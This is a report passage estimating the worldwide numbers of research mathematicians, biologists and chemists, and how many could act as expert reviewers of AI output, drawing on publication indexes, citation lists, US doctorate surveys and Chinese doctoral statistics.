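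Society memberships are of the same order of magnitude. The American Mathematical Society (AMS) page *What Do Mathematicians Do?* counts over 35,800 individual members of the four leading American societies in the mathematical sciences, plus at least 10,000 students and others. The page is undated and probably old. Some members live abroad, some mainly teach, and many mathematicians belong to no society. Adding up memberships worldwide would not help much, because most mathematical societies are small. The Société Mathématique de France names the AMS, with nearly 15,000 members, as the exception.

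Papers on arXiv, the public server where mathematicians post work before publication, could in principle give a count that leans towards pure mathematics, but the usual statistics are for papers, so the number of authors has to be inferred. *Developing a 21st Century Global Library for Mathematics Research* (2014) reports 24,176 new mathematics papers on arXiv in 2012. If each paper had two authors and each author signed one or two papers a year, there would be between 24,000 and 48,000 authors. The number of papers had been growing by about 14% a year since 2008, so a count for 2026 would be considerably higher. In 2012 MathSciNet added 92,191 journal articles, while Web of Science listed only 23,760 papers under mathematics, so a count of mathematicians from Web of Science would start from about a quarter of the literature that MathSciNet covers.

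Job titles and faculty lists don't work well for counting specialists in this field. Around 2010, Crank tried in *Counting Statisticians* to find a figure that the American Statistical Association could give for the number of statisticians. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 20,000 in May 2008, but excluded university faculty and managers. Crank thought that faculty in statistics departments could be counted, but saw no good way to find the statisticians in other departments. Even the number of new doctorates differed among three official or professional sources, and Crank concluded that he did not know how many statisticians there were.

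Counting by job title can also make the total far too high. An old estimate from the National Academies put the American workforce of mathematical scientists at 100,000 to 150,000, but American universities had awarded only 24,000 doctorates in mathematics and statistics in the previous 40 years. At least three-quarters of that workforce must have had no such doctorate. The Mathematics Genealogy Project, an online record of who supervised whose doctorate, avoids this problem, but its records go back centuries and do not show who stayed in research.

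### The figure of 80,000

The number of professional mathematicians worldwide is sometimes given as 80,000, a figure with no known original source. It appears in *Mathematician*, an article in a machine-written encyclopedia that describes itself as fact-checked by the AI model Grok. The article attributes the figure to unnamed "estimates" and doesn't define "professional", give a year or explain how the figure was reached.

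The figure of 80,000 is plausible for mathematics proper, where the range above is 50,000 to 180,000, but much too low for everyone active in the mathematical sciences. Many other round numbers also fall within that range, so the agreement is not evidence that anyone counted 80,000 mathematicians.

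## How unevenly research output is spread, and how small the top tier is

Most authors publish one or two papers, and a few publish hundreds. Two old rules of thumb describe this unevenness. Estimators sometimes use them to fill in missing numbers, but neither is reliable enough for that.

### Lotka's law

Alfred J. Lotka proposed that the share of authors in a field who have written *n* papers is proportional to 1/*n*². For every hundred authors with one paper there should be 25 with two and 11 with three. The shares must add up to 1, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … comes to π²/6, or about 1.645, so

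share of authors with *n* papers = (6/π²) / *n*² ≈ 0.61 / *n*²

Under this law 61% of authors have one paper, 15% have two and 24% have three or more. The share with at least ten is

0.61 × (1/10² + 1/11² + 1/12² + …) ≈ 0.61 × 0.105 ≈ 6.4%

Lotka's law, with its exponent of 2, doesn't fit mathematicians. Only 32% of the authors in the MathSciNet sample had a single paper. That sample lacks newcomers, but the share was still only 44% in the whole of zbMATH Open. The usual fix is to let the exponent vary by field, but no single exponent fits both ends of the distribution for mathematicians. An exponent of 1.4 gives the 32%, but it also implies that 13% of mathematicians have written 100 papers or more, when only about 10% of the sample had written 29 or more.

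Narrow topics depart from the law in the other direction. *Knowledge Mapping of Enterprise Network Research in China* covers 968 researchers, of whom 83.6% had written only one paper on the subject. Many of them presumably publish mainly on other subjects, like the one-paper authors on recurrence plots.

Any count that sets a minimum number of papers needs the field's own distribution of output, because the same minimum can remove very different shares of authors. Raising it from one paper to three removes 76% of authors under Lotka's law and more than half of those in zbMATH Open. It removes 98% in the literature on online medical consultations, where *Global trends and thematic evolution in online consultation with digital health technologies* found that 309 of 14,660 authors had three or more papers.

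### Price's square-root law

In 1963 Derek de Solla Price suggested that half the papers in a field come from a number of authors equal to the square root of the total. In a field of 10,000 authors, 100 would write half the papers. The mathematical sciences have an estimated 250,000 active researchers, so 500 would write half the papers there.

Price's law can be derived from Lotka's, but only under a condition that large fields cannot meet. If Lotka's law holds up to a most prolific author with *n*max papers, the authors who account for half the output are those with at least

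*m* = 0.749 × √*n*max

papers each. For these authors to number as few as the square root of the total, the most prolific author must have written about two-thirds as many papers as the field has authors. That is conceivable in a field of 100 people. In a field of 15 million authors, someone would need ten million papers.

Analysts often use the formula for *m* to pick out a field's "core authors", who should account for about half the papers if Price's law holds. In the online consultation literature, the 309 core authors wrote 24% of the papers, whereas the law predicts that 121 people would write half. Core authors wrote 20.7% of the papers in Chinese enterprise network research and 5.7% in *Dispersion and Disparity*, a study of research on climate change communication. *A Bibliometric Analysis of Nurses' Job Satisfaction From 2004 to 2023* credits its core with 63.1%, but this apparent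 success is probably an error, because the paper sets the threshold as though the most prolific author had six papers and later gives that author 46. Using 46 would have raised the minimum from about two papers to just over five and made the core much smaller.

### Authors who publish every year

Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans (2014), in *Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce*, looked for a top tier of researchers who publish every year. Of the 15,153,100 author identifiers in Scopus with anything published between 1996 and 2011, only 150,608 (1%) had at least one item in each of the 16 years. This group's names were on 41.7% of the 25.8 million items from the period, and on 2,778 of the 3,190 papers with more than 1,000 citations. Under Price's law, about 3,900 people, the square root of 15 million, would account for half the papers. The group was almost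 forty times that size and still accounted for less than half.

The 41.7% overstates the core's contribution, because a paper counts if any of its authors belongs to the core. Members averaged 123 items each and everyone else 4.9, so the core filled about 20% of all author places. The core's share of highly cited papers is overstated in the same way, since a long author list is more likely to include at least one member.

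The 1% figure, however, understates the share of established researchers, because the denominator includes the 58% of identifiers with publications in only one year and the numerator excludes anyone who started after 1996, however regularly they published afterwards. Ioannidis and colleagues estimated from retention rates that 16,877 people began a run of at least 16 consecutive years of publishing in 1997, and that the yearly number of starters had risen to 26,562 by 2003. Adding the starters from those seven years to the original core gives nearly 300,000 people who were in such a run in 2003, about twice the published figure.

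The size of the core also depends on how often someone has to publish to be counted. Requiring one item every two years, which is a fairer test for mathematicians, raises it from 150,608 to 465,181, or 3.1% of authors. Requiring five items every year cuts it to 15,464.

In a random sample of 10,000 core members, 33% worked in medical research (roughly 50,000 people when scaled up to the whole core), 15.7% in mathematics or physics (24,000), 12% in chemistry (18,000) and 4.8% in biology, excluding specialties such as brain research (7,000). Only 1.5% worked in industry, compared with 6.5% of authors outside the core, so the core is a poor place to look for people who could judge industrial chemistry or software.

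All this describes a period that ended fifteen years ago. Finocchi and colleagues found that the number of publications grew faster than the number of authors between 1991 and 2020, so a larger share of authors would probably pass the same test today.

### The Stanford–Elsevier list

The best-known list of top scientists is based on citations. John Ioannidis of Stanford University produces it with Elsevier from Scopus data, and the newest edition is Ioannidis (2026), *August 2026 data-update for "Updated science-wide author databases of standardized citation indicators"*. One version counts citations over a whole career, and the other counts only those received in 2025, the latest year covered.

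Authors are ordered by a composite score. Ioannidis, Baas and colleagues (2026), in *Science-wide mapping of institutions based on affiliated authors' impact*, list its six ingredients:

- total citations
- the h-index, which is the largest number *h* such that the author has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each
- the hm-index, a version of the h-index that adjusts for co-authorship
- citations to papers the author wrote alone
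- citations to papers the author wrote alone or as first author
- citations to papers the author wrote alone, as first author or as last author

The six ingredients overlap by design. A citation to a paper someone wrote alone counts directly toward four of them, while a citation to a paper on which that person was a middle author counts directly toward only the total. Either citation can also raise the other two ingredients, which are indexes.

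To be listed, an author must be among the top 100,000 in all of science or in the top 2% of one of 174 subfields. Authors can qualify on scores with or without self-citations. The subfield rule determines nearly all of the list's membership, and it keeps mathematicians from losing out to researchers in fields with higher citation counts. The 2% is a share of authors with at least five full papers, of whom Scopus had 10.9 million in August 2025. That edition listed 230,333 people for career-long impact and 236,313 for single-year impact.

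*Top-cited scientists in clinical medicine by country* (Loess, 2026) counts 249,310 names on the single-year list in the 2026 edition, 76,155 of them in clinical medicine. *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions* (Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller breakdown by field, based on the August 2024 edition.

| Main field, August 2024 edition | Career-long list | Single-year list |
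|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and statistics | 2,693 | 2,719 |
| Chemistry | 14,911 | 15,189 |
| Biology | 8,656 | 8,663 |
| Biomedical research | 16,898 | 16,690 |
| Clinical medicine | 67,839 | 68,343 |
| Information and communication technologies | 15,087 | 15,175 |
| All 20 fields | 217,097 | 223,152 |

The single-year list grew by 12% between the two editions, and its clinical medicine section grew by 11%. If the other fields grew at a similar rate, the 2026 edition has about 3,000 people in mathematics and statistics, 17,000 in chemistry and 9,700 in biology. Law is not one of the 20 fields.

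These totals don't measure how many top scientists there are, because the makers of the list chose the 2% cutoff, and the list grows as more people reach five papers. But 2,719 people at 2% implies about 136,000 authors in mathematics and statistics with five or more papers. That fits reasonably well with the estimates of 250,000 active people across the mathematical sciences and 100,000 in mathematics proper, although the Scopus figure includes some who have stopped publishing or died.

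Within a subfield, the top tier is small. *FIU researchers named among the world's most-cited scientists* (Escalona Guerrero, 2026) reports that the 2026 edition of the ranking includes 22,436 researchers in medical informatics. The top 2% is therefore about 450 people worldwide.

The data company Clarivate has a much shorter list. Wang and Wan (2026), writing in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, report that it has 6,802 names for 2026, after checks for suspiciously prolific authors and excessive self-citation. Clarivate's *2026 Analysis* shows 60 awards in mathematics, too few people to referee a year's papers in the field even if they did nothing else. It also shows 281 awards in chemistry, 283 in biology and biochemistry, 461 in clinical medicine and 118 in computer science, with 3,251 more for influence across several fields.

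### Does output show the ability to judge?

Publishing every year is a good reason to think someone can judge research, because they have to keep up with the literature, know which methods tend to fail, and have had referees criticize their own work in detail many times. MathSciNet's editors rely on similar reasoning when they ask that reviewers have several published papers.

But researchers in the top 2% have usually published far more than several papers. In the 2025 edition, 97% of listed authors had at least 40 published items, although the number of papers plays no part in the score, according to the list's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A mathematician who publishes two papers a year, a good pace in the field, would need twenty years to reach 40. The list therefore leaves out nearly all younger mathematicians, including many who work most closely with the newest techniques.

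The career-long list favors senior researchers. Half the people on the 2024 version first published in about 1987 or earlier, and some have died. On the single-year list, the median first publication year is about ten years later, but Ioannidis and colleagues warn that this list may be easier to game through fake papers and groups of researchers who agree to cite one another.

Collaboration also raises output. A chemist who runs a group of thirty can be last author on many papers a year without having checked every experiment in them, and last authorship counts towards the score. In mathematics, alphabetical author lists mean that the middle author of a three-person paper loses credit because of their surname. Two-person papers are little affected, since one author is first and the other last.

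Retractions give some idea of how carefully prolific authors check the papers they sign. Ioannidis and colleagues found that 3.3% of authors on the 2024 career-long list had at least one retracted paper, excluding retractions that were purely the publisher's fault. Among the 1,000 highest scorers, the share was 13.8%. Authors with a retraction had a median of 270 published items, against 160 for the rest. These figures are imperfect evidence of carelessness, because authors who publish more have more papers that could be retracted, and responsible scientists should withdraw a paper after an honest mistake. Still, some cases are hard to excuse. *Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions* found that several authors with many retractions were among the top-cited for their careers.

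For moderately productive researchers, publishing every year seems to add little influence by itself. When the 2014 study compared people with the same number of papers, those who had published in all 16 years were cited no more than those who had missed one year, as long as they had fewer than 50 papers.

These studies measure papers, citations and retractions, but not how well anyone reviews, so the link between a strong record and good judgment remains an assumption. The list's makers don't assume it, and their *Frequently Asked Questions* state that some listed scientists may not be excellent and that unlisted ones may do good work.

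About nine times as many people review for MathSciNet as the list probably names in mathematics and statistics. Some reviewers will be on the list under physics or computing, but most of the people editors trust to read and describe new mathematics cannot be top-cited mathematicians.

### How large a top tier to assume, and when to use it

A top tier of 1% to 3% of authors is defensible if it means people with a long and influential record. The yearly core gives 1%, the two-year core 3% and the citation list 2%, though the list's percentage applies only to authors with five papers. For mathematics and statistics, that means about 3,000 people. The same fraction is too small for research-level specialists, because mathematical reviewers alone make up 11% to 14% of active researchers, and that is a lower limit.

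Most oversight does not need top-tier researchers. A doctoral student can often grade answers against an answer key. The best person to check a new proof is whoever has recently used its main technique, which may well be a postdoctoral researcher with six papers. A practising cardiologist is better placed to check a treatment plan than a highly cited one who no longer sees patients.

Long experience matters more for judging whether a result is important, or whether someone proved it decades ago under another name. It also helps in choosing problems for an evaluation and settling disputes between competent referees. These tasks come up much less often than routine checking. If ordinary specialists read all 722 papers in the October release and referred one in twenty to the top tier, the top tier would have 36 papers to read.

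## Doctorates and working researchers in biology and chemistry

About 650,000 people worldwide do research in biology, with a plausible range of 400,000 to a million. About 300,000 do research in chemistry, with a plausible range of 150,000 to 450,000. The best evidence for both fields is American government data on who earns a doctorate and what they do afterwards, whereas for mathematics it was two carefully kept indexes of authors. The American data give a fairly firm number for the United States and a much looser one for the world.

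### Turning yearly awards into a stock

American universities awarded 9,797 research doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences and 2,738 in chemistry in 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate*. The agency's *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities* defines a research doctorate as a degree that prepares students to make original contributions and requires a dissertation or something equivalent. Medical degrees don't count, so these figures exclude physicians who run laboratories but don't have a PhD.

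The awards are a flow. In a field of constant size, they imply a stock of

researchers = awards per year × years in a career × share who do research

The length of a working life can be estimated from how long ago employed people earned their doctorates. According to the agency's *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers, by fine field of doctorate*, a set of tables based on its Survey of Doctorate Recipients, 28,100 employed Americans with life-science doctorates in 2023 had earned the degree 21 to 25 years earlier, or about 5,600 for each year. Another 56,450 had earned it more than 25 years earlier. This older group equals about ten more years of graduates, which suggests a working life of roughly 35 years, or a little longer if the older classes were smaller.

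The share who stay in research comes from the same survey, in which respondents name the two activities that take up the most hours in a typical work week. The low case below includes those who put research and development first, and the high case adds those who put it second. The biology column excludes agriculture, food science and natural resources, which the agency groups with the life sciences.

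| Employed US residents with a US doctorate, 2023 | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| All employed | 208,850 | 69,150 |
| Research is the main activity (low case) | 95,400 (46%) | 28,900 (42%) |
| Research is the first or second activity (high case) | 133,350 (64%) | 42,350 (61%) |

With these shares, the formula gives:

- biology, low case: 9,797 × 35 × 0.457 ≈ 157,000
- biology, high case: 9,797 × 35 × 0.638 ≈ 219,000
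- chemistry, low case: 2,738 × 35 × 0.418 ≈ 40,000
- chemistry, high case: 2,738 × 35 × 0.612 ≈ 59,000

All four results are too high. They exceed the survey's counts of researchers by 64% in biology and 39% in chemistry. The research shares come from the survey itself, so the error must be in multiplying this year's awards by 35. That gives 343,000 working biologists, compared with 208,850 in the survey.

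The main reason is that neither field has had a constant size. People now close to retirement graduated in much smaller classes. American doctorates in all subjects have grown by an average of 3.0% a year since 1958. If biology and chemistry had grown at exactly that rate, the 35 classes now at work would add up to

1 + 1/1.03 + 1/1.03² + … + 1/1.03³⁴ ≈ 22.1

times the newest class. Using 22.1 in place of 35 gives 99,000 to 138,000 researchers in biology and 25,000 to 37,000 in chemistry. The biology figures are now within 4% of the survey's and the chemistry figures are 12% too low.

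Part of the remaining gap in chemistry may come from how the agency classifies doctorates. It uses a second set of field definitions for comparisons over time, and under these *Research doctorate recipients, by trend major field of doctorate and citizenship status* gives 3,031 chemistry doctorates for 2024, about 11% more. Starting from 3,031 brings the estimate within 3% of the survey. The close fit is partly luck, because the 3% growth rate used in the estimate is an average over every subject and more than six decades, and both fields have grown more slowly than that in the past ten years.

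Emigration explains little. People on temporary visas earned 24% of the doctorates in biology and 37% of those in chemistry. Of the visa holders with definite plans, 90% in biology and 87% in the physical sciences expected to stay in the United States. So only about 2% of new biologists and 5% of new chemists leave straight away, though more may leave later.

### Which of the survey's counts to use

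The credentialed pool in the United States, defined as for the other fields, is about 242,000 people in biology and 82,200 in chemistry, according to the agency's *U.S. residing doctoral scientists and engineers, by fine field of doctorate*. These totals include 25,900 retired biologists and 10,950 retired chemists, some of whom could still referee a paper. The line between the fields is partly arbitrary. The biology total includes 29,150 people with doctorates in biochemistry, and counting them under chemistry instead would enlarge the chemistry pool by about a third.

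Sampling error matters little compared with the choice between the low and high cases. The standard error on the low count of chemists is 850, while the high case adds 13,450 people for whom research comes second, such as professors who spend most of the week teaching and the rest running a research group.

The low case counts only doctorates who list research as their main activity, which in mathematics would exclude half of those who do research. Only 27% of employed mathematics doctorates list research first, but 54% list it first or second, largely because so many of them teach. The high case is therefore probably the better guide to who could judge research in biology and chemistry too, although it includes some managers who have little contact with the science. About half of employed biology doctorates, and 46% of those in chemistry, list management, sales or administration among their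 two main activities.

### Why the job statistics disagree

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts jobs by title, regardless of degree. For 2025 it counts 84,900 jobs for chemists and 24,900 for college and university chemistry teachers. In biology, it counts 315,400 jobs for biochemists and biophysicists, medical scientists, microbiologists, zoologists and other biological scientists, and 62,000 in college teaching. Both fields' totals are far above the survey's counts of researchers, for different reasons.

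Chemists typically enter the occupation with a bachelor's degree, according to the bureau's *Chemists and Materials Scientists*. A third of them work in chemical manufacturing and 11% in testing laboratories, where many presumably run established analyses. The agency's *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers working in science occupations* counts 19,700 people with a chemistry doctorate who worked as physical scientists outside teaching in 2023. Even if all of them worked as chemists, they would hold less than a quarter of the 84,900 chemist jobs.

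Many people with doctorates work outside their field. In chemistry, 9,300 worked as life scientists, and about 23,000, a third of those employed, worked outside the science occupations. In biology, 35% of those employed did. Some of these people probably manage research, since the bureau counts 112,200 natural sciences managers separately from scientists.

Even in biology occupations where a doctorate is normal, there are more jobs than people with US doctorates. Medical scientists typically have a medical degree or a PhD, usually in a life science, according to the bureau's *Medical Scientists*. Independent research in biochemistry and biophysics requires a PhD, according to its *Biochemists and Biophysicists*. Together, these two occupations had 216,200 jobs, but the survey found only 130,050 people with US doctorates in any subject working as life scientists outside teaching. The other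 jobs must belong mostly to physicians, people with master's degrees, and scientists who earned their doctorates abroad.

The survey's most important omission is scientists trained abroad, many of whom came to the United States specifically to do research. It leaves them out because it samples from American doctorates. Its count of 95,400 to 133,350 researchers in biology is therefore probably too low for the country's doctoral researchers as a whole. The size of the undercount is hard to estimate, partly because the job figures are not very stable either. The bureau's number for medical scientists rose 9%, from 165,300 in 2024 to 181,000 in 2025, and revised estimates may explain part of the increase.

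Society membership counts would not settle the disagreement. The American Chemical Society admits students, as well as chemists in other countries, so its membership count doesn't measure the number of researchers in the United States or worldwide. Biology is split among many specialist societies, and adding up their members would count some people several times.

### From the United States to the world

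One way to estimate the world total is to divide the American total by the American share of the world's doctorates. Price assumed in 2011 that a quarter of all researchers were in the United States. That is surely too high now that most people who publish research articles work in low- and middle-income countries. A US share of 10% to 20% of new doctorates in each field is reasonable, but it is an assumption. It gives 477,000 to 1.33 million researchers in biology and 145,000 to 424,000 in chemistry.

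The top of each range is too high, for the same reason that multiplying by 35 was. If a country's awards have grown by 8% a year, the 35 classes now working total 12.6 times the newest class, compared with 22.1 times at 3% growth. The same number of new doctorates then implies just over half as many researchers. A country that expanded its doctoral programmes quickly can therefore award as many doctorates as the United States long before it has as many working researchers.

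The other way to estimate the number is from publications. The single-year version of the August 2024 Stanford–Elsevier list had 15,189 people in chemistry and 25,353 in biology and biomedical research combined. If they are the top 2% of authors with at least five papers, there are about 760,000 such authors in chemistry and 1.27 million in biology. Many have since retired, died or left research. The estimates for mathematics implied that about 43% of people with three or more papers were still publishing, so 40% to 60% seems a fair range for the share of people with at least five who still are.

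| Route | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| US researchers divided by a 10–20% share of doctorates | 477,000–1,330,000 | 145,000–424,000 |
| Authors with five papers, 40–60% still active | 507,000–761,000 | 304,000–456,000 |
| Range adopted here | 400,000–1,000,000 | 150,000–450,000 |
| Central figure | 650,000 | 300,000 |

The range adopted for biology starts below the estimates from both routes because fast growth elsewhere lowers the bottom of the first route's estimate as well as the top. The citation list probably places some laboratory biologists who study cancer or immunity under clinical medicine. Counting them under biology would raise the second route's estimate.

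In chemistry the two routes overlap only in part. A doctoral student in a large chemistry group can reach five papers before graduating and may never publish again, so the author count includes people whom the doctorate count excludes. Chemists with doctorates can also spend a career in industrial research without reaching five papers, so the author count misses them. The American share of chemistry may also simply be close to 10%, in which case the doctorate route gives 289,000 to 424,000 before any correction for growth and the two routes agree well.

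These are estimates of active researchers, and the number of research-level specialists among them is certainly smaller.

### Industrial chemists and postdoctoral biologists

Chemists are more likely than biologists to work on turning research into products. Experimental development is one of the two main activities for 26% of employed chemistry doctorates, compared with 14% in biology. Basic research is a main activity for 20% in chemistry and 28% in biology. New graduates follow the same pattern. Only 18% of those in the physical sciences who went straight into an American job in 2024, without a postdoctoral position, went to academic employers.

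Researchers in industry often have good reasons not to publish, since their employers want patents or secrecy. Someone who has worked on paints for twenty years may have only two papers, both from graduate school, and still be the best available judge of a new paint formula from an AI system. An employer may also forbid outside work on anything close to its own products, which is where the person's judgment is most useful.

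Biology also has many industrial researchers. Across the life sciences, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics counts 110,000 employed doctorates in business or industry and 100,650 in education. Biology is more distinctive for its number of postdoctoral researchers, who hold temporary positions for further research training. More than half of new biology doctorates with definite plans in the United States take such a position. The rate is also above half in the physical sciences, but biology awards three and a half times as many doctorates as chemistry.

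If half of the 9,797 biologists who earn doctorates each year take postdoctoral positions and stay four years, there are about 20,000 of them at any time, or 15% of the high-case count of researchers in biology. If half of the 2,738 chemists do so for two years, there are about 2,700, or 6% of the high-case count in chemistry. These rough estimates use assumed lengths of stay and exclude postdoctoral researchers who trained abroad.

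Researchers in temporary positions are useful for oversight because they use current methods every day and are likely to notice a missing control or an implausible measurement. They have had less practice at judging whether a whole line of work holds up, and a list of willing reviewers would soon go out of date as their positions ended.

### Laboratory skill and judgment on paper

Biologists and chemists usually can't settle whether a claim about the world is correct just by reading it, as a mathematician with enough time can in principle do with a proof. Suppose an AI system proposes a ten-step synthesis of a new drug. An experienced organic chemist may see at once that the reagent in the fourth step would also attack another part of the molecule, and reject the plan. If nothing looks wrong, the chemist still doesn't know how well the synthesis would work. A yield of 90% at every step would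 leave 35% of the material at the end, while a yield of 80% would leave only 11%, and few people could tell from a written description which of the two to expect.

A reader of a biology paper can check whether an experiment had proper controls and enough animals, and whether the conclusion follows from the data, but not whether a cell line was contaminated.

Bench skill and the ability to judge research often belong to different people. The United States had 74,400 biological technicians and 60,000 chemical technicians in 2025. Many of them could carry out a difficult procedure better than the scientist who designed it but couldn't say whether the result supports a new theory. The head of a large laboratory may not have done bench work for ten years and may still be very good at finding the weak point in a manuscript. Counting only people who currently do laboratory work would include the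 technicians and exclude the laboratory head.

Biologists and chemists who read AI output mostly screen it. They can discard proposals that are obviously wrong and say which of the rest deserve an experiment. Confirming a proposal takes equipment, materials and often weeks of work, and an estimate of 650,000 biologists and 300,000 chemists doesn't show how much of these resources is available.

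## How fast doctorate production is growing, by country and field

American universities have lately awarded about 1% more doctorates each year, and Chinese universities about 10% more. Admitting more students now will do little to increase expert oversight before the mid-2030s, because a new doctoral student typically needs about ten years to become an independent researcher. Until then, the supply of experts depends mainly on how many people already in training stay, and there are signs that fewer will.

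### American doctorates since 1994

The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) publishes a series that allows comparisons over thirty years, NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients, by trend major field of doctorate*. The growth rates below follow from its counts:

yearly growth = (last count / first count)^(1/years) − 1

| Field | 1994 | 2024 | Growth per year, 1994–2024 | 1994–2004 | 2004–2014 | 2014–2024 |
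|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fields | 41,034 | 58,131 | 1.2% | 0.3% | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| Biological and biomedical sciences | 5,371 | 9,700 | 2.0% | 1.4% | 3.7% | 0.9% |
| Chemistry | 2,257 | 3,031 | 1.0% | −1.3% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Mathematics and statistics | 1,118 | 2,093 | 2.1% | −0.4% | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Computer and information sciences | 903 | 2,982 | 4.1% | 0.5% | 7.7% | 4.1% |

Most of the growth came between 2004 and 2014, and only computer science has kept growing quickly since. In mathematics and statistics, that decade accounts for 798 of the 975 additional doctorates a year. A forecast for the field based on the thirty-year average would use a growth rate almost twice the recent one. Awards in the field fell by 3% between 2023 and 2024.

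Comparing these counts with the agency's detailed-field totals, which use different categories, can make growth look like decline. Chemistry doctorates appear to fall by 7%, from 2,939 in 2019 in the table's categories to 2,738 in 2024 in the detailed ones. Counted in the same categories in both years, they rose by 3%.

Smaller categories are even less reliable. Within mathematics and statistics, the row labelled "Mathematics" fell from 635 doctorates in 2014 to 227 in 2024, while the row for other mathematics and statistics grew from 356 to 913, so the combined total rose from 991 to 1,140. Many of the doctorates missing from the first row were probably counted in the second. In 2021 the survey replaced its 334 field codes with more than 1,600, and NCSES warns that earlier and later figures may not be comparable. The new codes can't explain the whole fall in the "Mathematics" row, because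 it had already dropped to 445 by 2019. The combined total was 1,218 in 2019, so it may have declined slightly since then.

Specialties within a growing field can also follow very different trends. Biochemistry and biophysics had 927 new doctorates in 1994 and 926 in 2024, while bioinformatics, biostatistics and computational biology together went from 72 to 805. The number of new specialists each year who could judge a claim about enzyme chemistry has therefore hardly changed in thirty years, even though new doctorates in biology as a whole have grown by 80%.

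### China's doctorates

Accounts of China's doctoral output often cite two figures for 2023. Global Times' *China had 3.65 million graduate students on campus in 2022* (2023) gives an education ministry official's count of 75,200 new doctoral graduates. Times Higher Education's *China's PhD expansion 'delays' graduate employment challenges* (2024) gives 612,500 doctoral students, 10% more than the year before. The ministry's statistical bulletin for 2025, *2025 年全国教育事业发展统计公报* (2026), gives much higher numbers, with 112,900 doctoral graduates, 753,600 doctoral students and 201,600 new entrants.

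Going from 75,200 to 112,900 in two years would mean growth of more than 22% a year, which is hard to believe. The official's figure probably covers a narrower group. *What Drives the Transformation* (Niu and Xiao, 2025) counts 88,036 doctoral degrees awarded in 2022, including professional doctorates, which put practical competence ahead of research. A better starting point is the ministry's total of 62,578 graduates for 2019, reported in *China is Fast Outpacing U.S. STEM PhD Growth* (Zwetsloot, Corrigan and colleagues, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Output grew by 10.3% a year from 2019 to 2025, compared with only 2.8% a year from 2010 to 2019.

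The CSET study also projected that China would award 77,179 doctorates in science, engineering, agriculture and medicine in 2025. Zwetsloot and colleagues based this on the 83,134 students who entered in 2019 and the ratio in previous years of 93 graduates for every 100 entrants six years earlier. The projection now looks too low. According to Niu and Xiao, the four fields made up 78.84% of doctorates in 2022. The same share of 112,900 doctorates is about 89,000, which is 15% above the projection. For the projection to be right, the four fields' share would need to have fallen to 68%.

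A total of 89,000 is also more than the number of students who entered in 2019, so many of the graduates must have started later. Zwetsloot and colleagues had pointed out that their estimate might be conservative because most Chinese doctoral students finish in three to five years. Their projection for the United States, by contrast, was too high. They expected 38,852 doctorates in comparable fields in 2024, and the NCSES series gives about 36,600.

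China's lead is smaller in mathematics and the natural sciences, the fields that matter here, than across all doctorates. About 24% of its doctorates in 2022 were in natural science, which includes mathematics, chemistry and biology. If that share held, China awarded roughly 27,000 of these doctorates in 2025, one and a half times the 18,400 or so that American universities awarded in mathematics and the natural sciences in 2024. Engineering is the largest Chinese field, at 38%.

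Many of the graduates don't go on to do research. Universities and research institutes hired fewer than 40% of the 2023 graduates, and companies hired more than a fifth. Zwetsloot and colleagues cite studies suggesting that most Chinese doctoral graduates take jobs with little or no research and development. If so, applying the shares of American graduates who go into research to China's graduates would overstate the number of new researchers.

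The number of doctoral graduates in China will almost certainly keep rising for several years. New entrants rose from 138,951 in 2022 to 201,600 in 2025, an average of 13% a year. If 93% of the 2025 entrants finish, China will produce about 187,000 doctoral graduates a year by around 2030. Growth may slow after that. Ka Ho Mok, provost of the Hang Seng University of Hong Kong, told Times Higher Education that falling birth rates would gradually shrink higher education, and that doctoral places partly serve to delay graduates' search for work.

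### Other countries

China awarded 53,000 science and engineering doctorates in 2022 and the United States awarded 45,000 in 2023, far more than any other country, according to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026). The Board's definition includes social science but apparently not medicine, so China's lead looks narrower than in the CSET figures.

Comparisons by field are harder because countries report late and classify fields differently. The latest Indian data in NCSES's *S&E doctoral degrees awarded, by field and selected country* (2026) are for 2021. China includes computer science under engineering, so a direct comparison with the American categories would show no Chinese doctorates in computer science.

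In the rich countries of the OECD, which include Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and most of the European Union, the average share of people aged 25 to 64 with a doctorate rose from 0.9% in 2014 to 1.3% in 2023, Niu and Xiao report. The share grew by about 4% a year, although rounding allows anything from 3% to 5%, and the average doesn't show which countries grew. Because the share covers everyone who holds a doctorate, its growth doesn't mean that universities are awarding 4% more doctorates each year. France awarded 14,900 in 2025, up 1% after a 3% fall in 2024, according to the French Ministry of Higher Education and Research's *Les docteurs diplômés en 2025* (2026). First-year doctoral enrolment there rose by 0.4%, and the share of first-year students with funding fell by two percentage points to 79%.

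### Ten years from enrolment to independence

A biologist who spends six years on a doctorate and four as a postdoc needs ten years to become independent. Those who start in 2026 will be working independently in 2036, and those who become independent in 2030 started in 2020. Physicians who also train as researchers usually need longer. A Chinese student who finishes a doctorate in four years, or a mathematician who goes straight into a permanent job, needs less time. Some people can referee before they finish training, but few editors would rely on a second-year student to judge an unfamiliar proof.

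The delay may be getting longer. Among new American doctorate recipients with definite plans, the share taking postdoctoral positions rose between 2023 and 2024 by eight percentage points in the physical sciences, seven in biology and six in computer science, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. Some may have taken these positions because they couldn't find permanent ones.

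Many doctoral graduates in China are still in their first research job. If the CSET figures and projections are roughly right, China awarded about 47% of its 2010–2025 doctorates in science, engineering, agriculture and medicine from 2020 onward.

### What 2% more doctorates a year would add

Suppose a field awards 1,000 doctorates a year, awards have grown by 3% a year for decades, and people work for 35 years. By the flow-to-stock formula, it has about 22,100 people. The next five years could go in two ways:

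| | Awards stay at 1,000 | Awards grow by 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| New doctorates over five years | 5,000 | 5,308 |
| Retirements over five years | 1,943 | 1,943 |
| People in the field afterwards | 25,200 | 25,500 |

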